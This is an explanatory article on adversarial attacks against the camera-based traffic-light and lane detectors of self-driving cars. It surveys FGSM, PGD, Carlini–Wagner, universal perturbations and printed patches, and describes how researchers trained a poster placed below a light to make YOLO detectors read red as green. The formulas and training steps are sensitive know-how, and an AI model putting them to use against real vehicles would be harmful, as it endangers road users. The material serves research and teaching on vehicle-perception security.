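# Adversarial attacks on traffic-light and lane detection in self-driving cars, and the defences taught to students

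## How does a car read traffic lights and lane lines from a camera?

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use cameras and neural networks to find traffic lights and lane lines. A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. An attacker can make its output wrong by making small changes to the input image. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation. Researchers have used printed posters, laser light, marks on the road and tampered training data to make these networks label a red light green or put a lane line in the wrong place. Universities now set simpler versions of these attacks, and the defences against them, as coursework.

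How much such an error matters depends on how much of the driving the system does. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on attacking and defending driving AI, describes the industry's scale of automation. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, nobody needs to be ready to take over, but the car can operate only in limited places or conditions. Lane lines matter most at Level 2, where automated lane centring keeps the car in the middle of its lane. A Level 4 car in a city has to be able to read traffic lights.

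Most of the systems that researchers have attacked divide the work among modules. Perception detects objects, lights and lanes in the sensor data, localisation determines the car's position, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning selects a path. In 2022, Shen and colleagues found that this modular design was the predominant one in industry. Carmakers have since moved further towards single networks that turn camera images directly into a driving path.

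### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional neural network, the usual kind for images, slides small grids of weights called filters across the photograph. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where that piece of the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a bright spot on a dark background. These sums form a new grid, and the next layer of filters slides across that one, so successive layers respond to larger shapes, from edges to a round lamp to a housing with three lamps. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer. For a picture of a single traffic light, the scores might be 0.90 for red, 0.06 for yellow and 0.04 for green.

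The software learns its weights during training. It compares its scores for each image with the correct label and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores were. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct answer. If the light is red and red scored 0.90, the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11; if red scored 0.10, the loss is about 2.30. The gradient of the loss gives the slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The software then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over thousands of labelled images.

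An attacker can apply the same calculation to pixels by holding the weights fixed and computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss. The two standard methods for making adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), both start from it. A colour photograph of 1280 × 720 pixels holds almost 2.8 million values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the scores.

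### Two designs for traffic lights

Apollo, the open-source driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, consults a map before it analyses the camera image. *Traffic Light Perception*, which documents Apollo 2.0, describes a high-definition map that stores each traffic light as four corner points in three dimensions. As the car nears a junction, the software looks up the lights ahead and calculates where their corners should appear in the image. The car has a telephoto and a wide-angle camera. Apollo uses the image with the longest focal length that still shows all the lights, because each light covers more pixels in that image.

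The calculated spot can be far from where the light appears in the image, since the map, the car's estimated position and the camera's calibration all contain errors. Apollo therefore marks a larger rectangle around the spot, called the region of interest, and runs a detector on that part of the image. The detector is a convolutional network that draws boxes around anything it classifies as a traffic light. When the region holds several lights, Apollo keeps the box closest to the calculated spot, as Tang, Shen and Chen explain in *Fooling Perception via Location*.

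A second network, the classifier, then gives the box four probabilities, one each for red, yellow, green and black. The most probable colour becomes the light's status if its probability is high enough. Otherwise, Apollo sets the status to black, which in this case means "not certain". The status "unknown" means that the detector found no light in the region. Tang and colleagues write that the planning module then stops the car, because the map shows a light that the camera did not detect. A final step checks the colour against recent frames.

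The region of interest saves computing time and keeps out lights that belong to other lanes or junctions. TIER IV's *Detection*, a design document for traffic-light recognition, describes a system that, like Apollo, uses map information to locate the part of the image that needs attention. But somebody must map the street first, including the height of each light, as Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) note in *TLD-READY*.

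Other systems find a traffic light and read its colour in one step. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that treat red and green lights as two different kinds of object, much as a general detector separates buses from bicycles. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) names YOLO ("you only look once") as the most used architecture for traffic lights. YOLO detectors process the whole image in a single pass and output boxes, each with a position, a confidence and a score for every class. The classes can be finer than three colours. The largest set in *TLD-READY* had 20, so a red left arrow and a plain red light counted as different things. The one-step design is attractive because it is fast. The YOLOv7 model in *TLD-READY* needed 16 to 24 milliseconds per image on an ordinary graphics card, against a limit of 100 milliseconds that the paper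 cites for safe braking in bad conditions.

The designs pose different problems for an attacker. In Apollo, a perturbation meant to change the colour must leave the detector's box intact, or the classifier won't run. In YOLO, one network produces both the box and the colour, and without a map it might detect a pattern anywhere in the picture as a light. But a one-step detector can be part of a larger system that has a map. *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights* (Polley, Polley and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, ATLAS, which combines YOLO's boxes with map positions and earlier frames before it assigns a colour.

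### Four ways to find a lane line

Boxes work poorly for lane lines. A lane line is long, thin and often half hidden behind other cars, and a box drawn around one line may contain several others, as He, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning*. Lane detectors therefore use other kinds of output. Sato and Chen (2022) sort these into four approaches in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*.

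Segmentation gives every pixel a probability of lying on a lane line. SCNN, a well-known segmentation model, produces a separate probability map for each lane, so its designers had to fix the maximum number of lanes beforehand. Segmentation is accurate but slow, since most of the pixels it labels are background. Other software must then turn the lane pixels into lines. Researchers who reverse-engineered a Tesla Model S found that it used segmentation.

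A lane line runs away from the car, so it crosses each row of the image about once. In row-wise classification, the network therefore lays a coarse grid over the image and picks the cell in each row most likely to contain the line. UltraFast, a model of this type, processes more than 300 images a second with 95.87% accuracy on a standard test, while SAD, a segmentation model, processes 75 a second with 96.64% accuracy. Row-wise classification works poorly in sharp bends, where a line can run almost level across the image and fill several cells of one row.

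In curve fitting, the network outputs the coefficients of an equation, for example x = ay³ + by² + cy + d, where y is the height in the image and x the sideways position. This takes so little computation that OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, runs on a device much like a smartphone. However, the method is less accurate and is biased towards straight lines, because most lines in the training images are straight.

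Anchor-based detectors start from a fixed set of straight candidate lines laid across the image. The network gives each candidate a score and a series of sideways offsets that bend it into the shape of the real line. Sato and Chen, in *WIP*, a 2022 workshop paper, list 95.63% accuracy for LaneATT, a model of this type, and 88.62% for the curve-fitting model PolyLaneNet. The way approaches are grouped varies between papers. *Breaking Down Monocular Ambiguity* (2025) counts row-wise classification among the anchor methods, and its fourth category is networks that predict separate points along the line.

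### From lane pixels to the steering wheel

In *Highway Hijackers*, Blazevic, Toch and Basic built the whole chain in a driving simulator. A segmentation network turns each camera image into probability maps, one per lane. The software then samples each map at regular intervals from bottom to top and keeps the points where the probability passes a threshold. This gives a series of coordinates for each line, still in the camera's perspective, where parallel lines converge towards the horizon.

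The next step converts the points to a bird's-eye view. A pixel fixes a direction but not a distance, so the conversion needs an extra assumption, namely that the road is flat. In the simplest case the camera looks straight ahead from a height h, with a focal length of f pixels. A road point that appears v pixels below the horizon and u pixels to the right of the image's centre then lies at

- distance ahead: Z = f·h / v
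- sideways position: X = u·h / v

A camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels might see two lane lines 100 pixels below the horizon and 120 pixels to either side of the centre. At that point the lines are 15 m ahead and 3.6 m apart, the width of a highway lane. This calculation assumes a flat road, so it fails on a hill. He and colleagues show that parallel lines then seem to spread or converge even when the network has found them correctly in the image.

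The software fits a second-degree curve through the converted points for each line. It then calculates the centre offset, which is the difference between the centre of the image and the midpoint between the two lines nearest the car. A feedback controller steers to reduce this offset, and the simulated car brakes if the network finds no lanes. OpenPilot follows the same logic with a more elaborate controller, which plans its steering to follow the line halfway between the left and right lane lines.

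No step in this chain checks whether a lane line is real. If the network in the example above places the left line 40 pixels too far to the right, the computed centre of the lane moves 0.3 m to the right, and the car steers right to follow it. The camera takes the next image from this new position, so errors can accumulate.

### Datasets and scores

Researchers train and test these networks on a few public collections of labelled images. The main ones for traffic lights are the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset (BSTLD), LISA and the DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD), which Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues (2023) compare in *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks*. The main ones for lanes are TuSimple and CULane.

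| Dataset | Recorded in | Images | Image size in pixels | Average light in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSTLD | San Francisco Bay Area | 13,427 | 1280 × 720 | 11 × 23 |
| LISA | San Diego, day and night | 43,007 | 1280 × 960 | 35 × 56 |
| DTLD | Eleven German cities | 40,979 | 2048 × 1024 | 16 × 51 |
| TuSimple | US highways, mostly by day | 6,408 | 1280 × 720 | – |
| CULane | Asian roads, with crowded, dark and unmarked scenes | about 133,000 | 1640 × 590 | – |

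Traffic lights are tiny in camera images, covering about 250 pixels on average in the BSTLD dataset. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) also found unlabelled lights in the LISA dataset.

Traffic-light detectors are usually scored by mean average precision. A predicted box normally counts as correct if it has the right label and an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the true box. IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real lights that the detector finds. Accepting less certain boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class, and mean average precision is the mean over all classes, between 0 and 1.

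High published scores can overstate how well a detector works on new images. In *TLD-READY*, most models scored up to 0.95 on validation images split off from the BSTLD and LISA training data, but no more than about 0.65 on separate test images. Part of the drop on BSTLD comes from one rare class, lights that are switched off; YOLOv7 scored 0.83 on red, yellow and green lights alone. On LISA, though, the same model scored only 0.54 for plain red lights. Detectors make many mistakes even without an attack, so an attack's success rate means little without the error rate on unaltered images.

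TuSimple's accuracy is the share of marked lane points for which the predicted line lies within 20 pixels. A line counts as found if at least 85% of its points pass this test. Researchers use the numbers of lines found, missed and falsely detected to compute F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). CULane also uses F1, but treats each line as a stripe 30 pixels wide and, according to *Eigenlanes* (2022), requires an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5 between the predicted and marked stripes.

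*PolyLaneNet* (2020) calls TuSimple's measure too permissive, and *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020), the paper behind LaneATT, says results on the dataset are already close to the maximum. With the example camera above, 20 pixels is 0.3 m of road at a distance of 15 m but 1.5 m at 75 m. Sato and Chen object that the score weighs near and far points equally and gives the car's own lane no more weight than its neighbours. They propose instead measuring lateral deviation, which is how far the car strays sideways from the lane centre when it steers by the network's output. In their simulations without attacks, models with better conventional scores tended to stray further. These results suggest caution about the scores, but Sato and Chen tested only one model per approach, which is too few to rank the designs.

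### What attackers want, and what they know

Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues distinguish three attacks on an object detector. The attacker can make it miss an object, detect one that is not there, or locate an object correctly but mislabel it. They regard mislabelling as the realistic threat for traffic lights, because a stored map can reveal that a light is missing and an invented light tends to look implausible. Yan and colleagues sort attacks by whether the car moves when it should stop, which can cause a collision, or stops when it should move, which can trap it and block traffic. Attacks on lane detectors usually aim to bend or shift a line, or add a false one, so that the car steers out of its lane.

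The attacker's knowledge matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has neither, but may still be able to feed the system images and watch its output, or buy the same model of car to practise on. In their workshop paper, Sato and Chen turned a white-box attack into a black-box one by estimating the gradient from repeated queries.

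Attacks also differ in where the change happens. A digital attack edits the image file or the camera stream, so the attacker controls exact pixel values but needs access to the car's software or data. A physical attack changes what the camera sees, for example with an adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern confined to one region of the scene. It needs no such access, but the pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Blazevic and colleagues simulated both kinds. They first pasted a patch into the camera stream, where it stayed at a fixed place in every image. In the other version, they laid it on the simulated road, where it appeared larger and shifted in the image as the car approached.

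## How is an image altered so that the model misreads it?

The standard white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives a slope for each pixel value, but they differ in how they use these slopes to alter the image. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by treating the loss as linear.

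### One step along the gradient

Let x be the image, written as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and let L(x, y) be the loss for the correct label y. A small change δ to the image then changes the loss roughly as follows, where g₁ to gₙ are the slopes:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible, but may not move any pixel value by more than ε. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the best choice for each is easy to find. If its slope is positive, the attacker raises the value by the full ε, and if the slope is negative, lowers it by ε. This gives the FGSM formula:

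x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1, so a pixel with a gentle slope changes as much as one with a steep slope. To get a particular wrong answer, such as green, the attacker computes the loss for the label "green" and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Suppose a linear model multiplies 1,000 inputs by their weights and adds the results to get a margin, the score for red minus the score for green. Each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. For one image the margin is 2.0, which gives red a probability of 88% if red and green are the only possible answers. FGSM with ε = 0.05 lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises the others by 0.05. Each change reduces the margin by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so all 1,000 changes reduce it by 2.5. The margin falls to −0.5, and the model classifies the light as green with a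 probability of 62%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.05, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical shift is only about 0.08 (0.0025 × √1,000). FGSM is about 30 times as strong here, and its advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For a 1280 × 720 photograph, which has 2.8 million values, the factor is almost 1,700. This is why a network that handles camera noise well can still fail on a perturbation no larger than that noise.

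Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. An ε of this size alters the image a lot, though people can still read the digits. Deep networks needed smaller changes. In one example, ε = 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph.

They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Later evidence is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output bends more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones, so the original and altered images don't lie on the same straight piece. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the wrong answer's score rose almost linearly from an original image to their adversarial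 version of it. Both can be true, since a line with many slight bends may still be nearly straight overall. The bends still make the slopes at the original image a less reliable guide as the attacker moves further from it.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by measuring the slopes again after every small step. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied works like this:

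1. Start from the original image plus random noise of at most ε per pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the image back into the allowed range. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the limit. If it is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, or for a fixed number of rounds.

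For example, if a pixel's original value is 0.60 and ε is 0.05, its value can't go above 0.65. If a step would take it from 0.64 to 0.66, the projection sets it to 0.65. FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε from the unaltered image. PGD would do no better than FGSM on the linear red-and-green model, because the slopes of a linear model are the same everywhere.

The loss of a real network has many peaks within the allowed range, so PGD might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments used handwritten digits and tiny photographs of objects, so this is weaker evidence for large road scenes. PGD has nevertheless become a standard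 way to test a model.

### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. They fixed the wrong answer t and looked for the smallest change δ that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel value between 0 and 1

The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty that applies until the attack works:

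f(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ)

These scores are logits, the raw numbers a network computes before converting them into probabilities. In the worked example, with green as the target, f starts at 2.0. If κ is 0, the penalty disappears once t has the highest score. A larger κ makes the search continue until t leads by κ, which gives a more confident mistake.

The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the search barely changes the image and the attack fails. If it is too large, the size of the change has little effect on the search. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeat the search to narrow c down to the smallest value that works. They also write each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1) and search over w, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 so that the search can't produce an impossible colour.

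"Smallest" depends on how one measures size, and Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each of three common measures. On the linear model above, they give these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Smallest change that turns red into green |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | The largest change to any one value | Just over 0.04 |
| L₂ | The square root of the sum of squared changes | About 1.26, with every input moving by about 0.04 |
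| L₀ | The number of values changed | At least 41 of the 1,000 inputs, each moving across its full range |

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Versions that used the ordinary training loss or the target's probability did worse than the one above. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost zero and hardly changes, so the search needs a very large c to get started. Further away, the probability changes much faster, and the same c makes f far outweigh the term for size.

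With the better version, the attack found a targeted adversarial example for every image tested. In an extreme case on Inception v3, a large photo classifier, it changed only the last binary digit of each pixel value. Finding such small changes may take thousands of gradient computations per image, while FGSM needs one. This is one reason FGSM is a common first exercise in student projects.

The method also works only on models that sort images into classes. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, left it out of their tests on networks that output a steering angle, because these networks have no competing class scores. They instead searched for a small change to the image that moved the steering output towards a chosen wrong value, and counted an attack as successful if the output moved by more than 0.3 on a scale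 from −1 to 1.

### Losses for boxes and lane maps

A traffic-light detector has many more outputs than a classifier. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) attacked YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector that divides the image into a grid and makes five predictions per cell. Each prediction contains a box's position, width and height, an "objectness" score for whether the box contains any object, and a score for each class. An attacker can build a loss from any of these numbers.

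Thys and colleagues tried to hide people from the detector with a printed patch held in front of the body. They designed patches to lower the "person" score, the objectness score, or the product of the two. They counted the detector's results on the unaltered images as 100%. The detector still found 87% of the people when the patch was random noise, 78% when it targeted the "person" score, 39% when it targeted the product, and 26% when it targeted objectness alone. Patches that targeted the "person" score tended to make the detector assign people to another class, and one came to look like a teddy bear.

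An attacker who wants a red light to read as green needs the opposite treatment of objectness. The box has to survive in the right place while its label changes. For posters mounted below traffic lights, Pavlitska and colleagues combined four terms:

L = α·L(class) + β·L(box) + γ·L(smoothness) + δ·L(green)

The class term is low when the detector labels the red light green, and the box term is low when the box stays in the correct position. The smoothness term favours gradual changes of colour. The last term penalises green areas in the poster, which the detector might otherwise report as an extra green light. The attacker chooses the four weights, shown as Greek letters, and uses PGD to lower the total.

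For a lane detector that uses segmentation, the attacker can draw the lane map that the network should produce. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, give the loss as an average over all N pixels of the map:

L = (1/N) · Σ loss(network's output at pixel i, attacker's label for pixel i)

The attacker lowers this loss with PGD-like steps. A change that helps one part of the map may harm another, so Metzen and colleagues ignore any pixel that already has the desired label with more than 75% confidence and direct the remaining steps at the other pixels. When the car is moving, a fixed map soon stops matching the road, so they take the network's own output for each image and edit only the part they want to change. They used this to remove pedestrians from the output, but the same approach could shift a lane line and leave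 the rest of the scene unchanged.

In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) ran this kind of attack on LaneNet, a lane segmentation network. They allowed every pixel value to change by up to 8/255. The real lanes vanished from the output, and the false ones overlapped the attacker's drawing with an average IoU of 0.720, higher than LaneNet's IoU on real lanes without an attack. When they could change only one square covering about 7% of the image, the average IoU fell to 0.205, even with no limit on the colours inside the square. The square changed the lane map only in the area around it, but Xu and colleagues judged this enough to make a car deviate.

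A drawn map is awkward to use with detectors that output curves or anchors. Sato and Chen wanted one goal that worked for all four types of lane detector, so they used the average sideways position of all detected lane lines, weighted by their probabilities. A value of 0.5 is the middle of the image. Raising the average moves the detected lines right, and lowering it moves them left. This goal is cruder than a lane map but closer to what the attacker cares about, which is where the car steers.

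### One pattern for many images

In the attacks described so far, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. A car's camera produces many images a second, and nobody knows in advance exactly what they will contain. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes the model misread most images it is added to.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current pattern already changed the classifier's answer, they moved on. Otherwise they computed the smallest extra change that would do so, added it to the pattern, and projected the pattern back within the size limit. They went through the set repeatedly until the pattern fooled the classifier on enough of the photographs.

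When computed from 10,000 photographs and limited to changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the patterns changed the answers for 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs fooled GoogLeNet more than 30% of the time. However, the method doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gives, and most of the altered photographs ended up with one of a few labels. Metzen and colleagues controlled the output by averaging the gradient over all their training images before each step.

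An adversarial patch is universal too, but there is no limit on how much it can change the colours in its small region. It corresponds to the last row of the table above, where a few large changes did the work of a thousand small ones. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained a patch p to maximise an average over images x, positions l and transformations t such as rotation and scaling:

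average of log P(target class | image x with patch p, transformed by t, at position l)

At each step, the software pastes the patch into random images at random places, computes the gradient and adjusts only the patch. One patch, designed to make a classifier see a "toaster", was printed as a sticker. A classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

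Brown and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a classifier has to give one answer for the whole picture, so a striking enough pattern can outweigh everything else. They expected a patch to have much less effect on the rest of the scene in a detector or segmentation network, and the narrow reach of the square on LaneNet fits that expectation.

### From the image file to the street

A perturbation that works in an image file can stop working once someone prints it and a camera photographs it from a slightly different angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this with expectation over transformation, which Brown and colleagues adapted for their patch. Instead of optimising for one exact image, the attacker optimises for the average result over many versions of it:

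maximise the average over t of [log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x))]

Each t is a random combination of changes that a real camera might produce, such as a different angle, brightness, position or amount of noise. At every step, the software draws new combinations, applies them to the altered image x′ and follows the average gradient. This only works if the software can compute gradients through the changes. The second term keeps the altered image similar to the original, and λ sets that term's weight.

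Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 altered images under 1,000 random transformations each, and the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. They also made solid objects by optimising the surface colours of a 3D model over random viewpoints. Of 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle, the classifier labelled 82 as "rifle" and only 2 as "turtle". It labelled a baseball as "espresso", the intended label, in 59 of 100 photographs.

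An attacker who allows for more variation generally needs a larger perturbation. This is a particular problem on the road, where an approaching car's camera captures a poster, or a patch painted to look like dirt on the asphalt, from a wide range of distances. The simulated transformations also only approximate real light and real cameras.

Printing adds two further requirements. From a distance, a camera blends neighbouring dots together, so very fine patterns are lost. Attackers therefore usually add a total-variation loss, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar values. Thys and colleagues compute it by comparing each patch pixel p(i, j) with the next one in each direction:

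L(tv) = Σ √[(p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²]

Printers also can't reproduce every colour on a screen. The non-printability score takes each pixel of the patch, finds the nearest colour in a list of printable ones, and adds up the differences. Both terms go into the total loss, so the optimiser settles on a smooth pattern in printable colours if one exists that still fools the model. The idea of making printability part of the goal comes from 2016 work on spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) describes that work. Brown and colleagues left printability out, and they suggest this may be why their printed patch had to be large to fool a phone app they hadn't trained it on.

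### Attacking without the weights

If a system returns scores, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from queries. *Week 3*, Li's university course notes on these attacks, describes how to do this with finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, submits the image, and sees how much the score changes. In the linear model, raising one input by 0.01 would change the margin by 0.0005 up or down, so its weight must be ±0.05. This takes 1,001 queries, one for each input and one for the original image. A 1280 × 720 colour photograph would take almost 2.8 million, so in practice attackers test many pixels at once or alter only a small patch.

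Some systems return only a final answer, such as "green", without a score. The attacker can then start from an image that the system already misreads and gradually make it more like the original, keeping only the changes that preserve the mistake. Li notes that these decision-based attacks need even more queries. An online service can also detect a large number of queries more easily, but an attacker who has bought the same car to practise on doesn't face that risk.

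The alternative is transfer, in which the attacker trains or downloads a similar model, runs a white-box attack on it, and uses the result on the real target. This can work because different networks trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the linear behaviour of networks, which means that a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights will also roughly line up with similar weights in another.

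How well an attack transfers to other models varies a great deal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for each of six classifiers and tried it on the other five. The one for VGG-19 fooled the others on 54% to 74% of images, and the one for GoogLeNet on 39% to 46%. Attackers can improve their chances by optimising against several models at once. Brown and colleagues trained patches on four classifiers and fooled a fifth that they hadn't used, although these patches had to be considerably larger than a white-box attack on a single image would need. The patches that hid people from YOLOv2 transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

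Attacks on driving models were less successful than those on classifiers. Deng and colleagues ran five attacks on three steering networks. With full access, four of the attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average, and the fifth, a multi-step version of FGSM, succeeded 36% of the time. Without access to the target model, the average over all attacks was 4%. Part of the gap between this and the classifier results may come from how success was defined. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any changed label, whereas Deng and colleagues required a large change in steering. An attacker at a red light has a similarly narrow goal, because making the detector report yellow or find no light at all would not achieve it.

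## Can a printed poster make a red light read as green?

Before anyone tried a poster, researchers attacked traffic-light recognition by editing image files. In *SITAR* (2024), Bo Yang and Jinqiu Yang used PGD against Apollo's whole pipeline, from the region of interest to the final colour. They wrote *TLR replicate* for the project, a copy of the pipeline in PyTorch, a library that computes gradients automatically. The copy takes an image and the positions where the map predicts traffic lights, and returns the detector's boxes, the colour scores and a list that matches each mapped light to a box.

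Yang and Yang selected 400 Apollo images and let the attack change pixels anywhere in the picture. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, they counted an attack as successful if it had any one of three effects:

- The detector no longer found the traffic light.
- The detector's box did not overlap the true one.
- The classifier gave the wrong colour.

These effects would have different consequences on the road. Apollo stops the car when the map shows a light that the detector can't find, so the first would block traffic but wouldn't send anyone through a red light. The third includes both green lights read as red and red lights read as green. A success rate that combines all three can't show how often a car would run a red light.

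Two student projects attacked Apollo's traffic-light recognition with FGSM. In *Adversarial example construction against autonomous vehicle*, the model withstood the attack. In *FGSM attacks on traffic light recognition of the apollo autonomous driving system*, the model withstood it in normal conditions but made mistakes in bright and rainy scenes. FGSM takes only one step, so withstanding it is weak evidence that a model would also resist PGD.

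All of these are digital attacks, as is the one by Wan and colleagues (2020), who computed a separate perturbation for each image. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska and colleagues tried to fool a traffic-light detector with a single printed pattern, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

### Why a traffic light is harder to attack than a sign

To attack road signs, people have put stickers on them or replaced them with printed copies. A traffic light usually hangs out of reach, and a sticker on its face could cover the lamps. The light also changes colour while a poster below it stays the same, so one pattern has to work with different colours. Most traffic lights take up few pixels in the image, which limits how much detail of a nearby pattern the camera can capture.

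Pavlitska and colleagues placed their patch directly below the light, where people often attach posters to the pole. A patch there can affect the label the detector assigns without covering the lamps, because the detector's later layers also respond to what surrounds the light.

The attack is white-box and is designed to change a light's label without moving its bounding box. All the printed posters were meant to turn red into green, which Yan and colleagues found harder than the reverse in their laser attack.

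### Training the poster

The software trains one patch for all the traffic lights in a set of labelled photographs. For each light, it does the following:

1. It scales the patch to two or three times the width of the light and pastes it directly underneath, if there is room in the picture.
2. It runs the detector and computes the loss, using "green" as the desired label for a red light.
3. It adjusts the patch in ten PGD steps and carries the new version over to the next light.

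The loss combines terms for class, box, smoothness and green. The first two are YOLO's own training losses, except that the class term uses the attacker's label instead of the correct one. The smoothness term is the total-variation loss. The green term blurs the patch's green channel and penalises the green that remains. For an attack on green lights, it can penalise red instead. Without the box and green terms, the optimiser might draw something like a green lamp on the poster, and the detector might still see the real red light.

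For the printed versions, Pavlitska and colleagues also used expectation over transformation, with random rotations, shifts and changes of brightness.

### Results on image files

Pavlitska and colleagues attacked YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 detectors from their earlier work on *TLD-READY*. They used the BSTLD, LISA, DTLD and HDTLR datasets and kept separate images for testing the patches. The last column of the table shows the scaling rule above applied to a light of average width.

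| Dataset | Classes | Average lights per image | Average width of a light | Width of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSTLD | 4 | 1.85 | 11 pixels | 22–33 pixels |
| LISA | 7 | 2.96 | 35 pixels | 70–105 pixels |
| HDTLR | 16 | 2.15 | 20 pixels | 40–60 pixels |
| DTLD | 20 | 7.02 | 16 pixels | 32–48 pixels |

The class and smoothness terms alone were enough to make the detector read red lights as green. The attack had more side effects on HDTLR and LISA, where the detector missed some lights and sometimes detected lights on the patch.

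BSTLD was the easiest dataset to attack. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that this is because it has the fewest classes, which leaves the detector fewer alternatives to green. The size of the lights doesn't explain it, since the attack worked better on larger lights within a single image and BSTLD has the smallest lights. But the datasets also come from different cities and cameras, so the number of classes is only a plausible explanation.

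YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. The researchers attribute this to YOLOv8's training, which uses more effective random changes to the images and stronger regularisation (techniques that stop a network from relying too much on the details of its training examples).

Pavlitska and colleagues also trained a patch to turn red arrows into green arrows. On HDTLR, this patch made YOLOv7 mislabel both red arrows and other types of green arrows, because arrow symbols look so similar. A car that misreads the direction of a green arrow may turn when only the traffic going straight has a green light. The researchers report the arrow attack only for image files.

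They describe the attack as strong on all four datasets but give no success rates or figures for the loss in average precision, so it is impossible to say how much more vulnerable BSTLD or YOLOv7 was.

### A traffic light for roadworks

Pavlitska and colleagues first tested printed posters with a mobile traffic light of the kind that controls alternating traffic at construction sites. They photographed it from 2 to 10 m away. They labelled 388 outdoor pictures of it, half showing red and half green, to choose a detector and train a patch.

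The choice of detector mattered because a patch that hides a red light proves little if the detector already does badly on red lights. Without a patch, a YOLOv7 model trained on BSTLD had an average precision of 0.997 for red and 0.996 for green. RT-DETR-X, a detector with a different design, had only 0.232 for red. If YOLOv7 misses a red light, the poster is therefore a much more likely cause.

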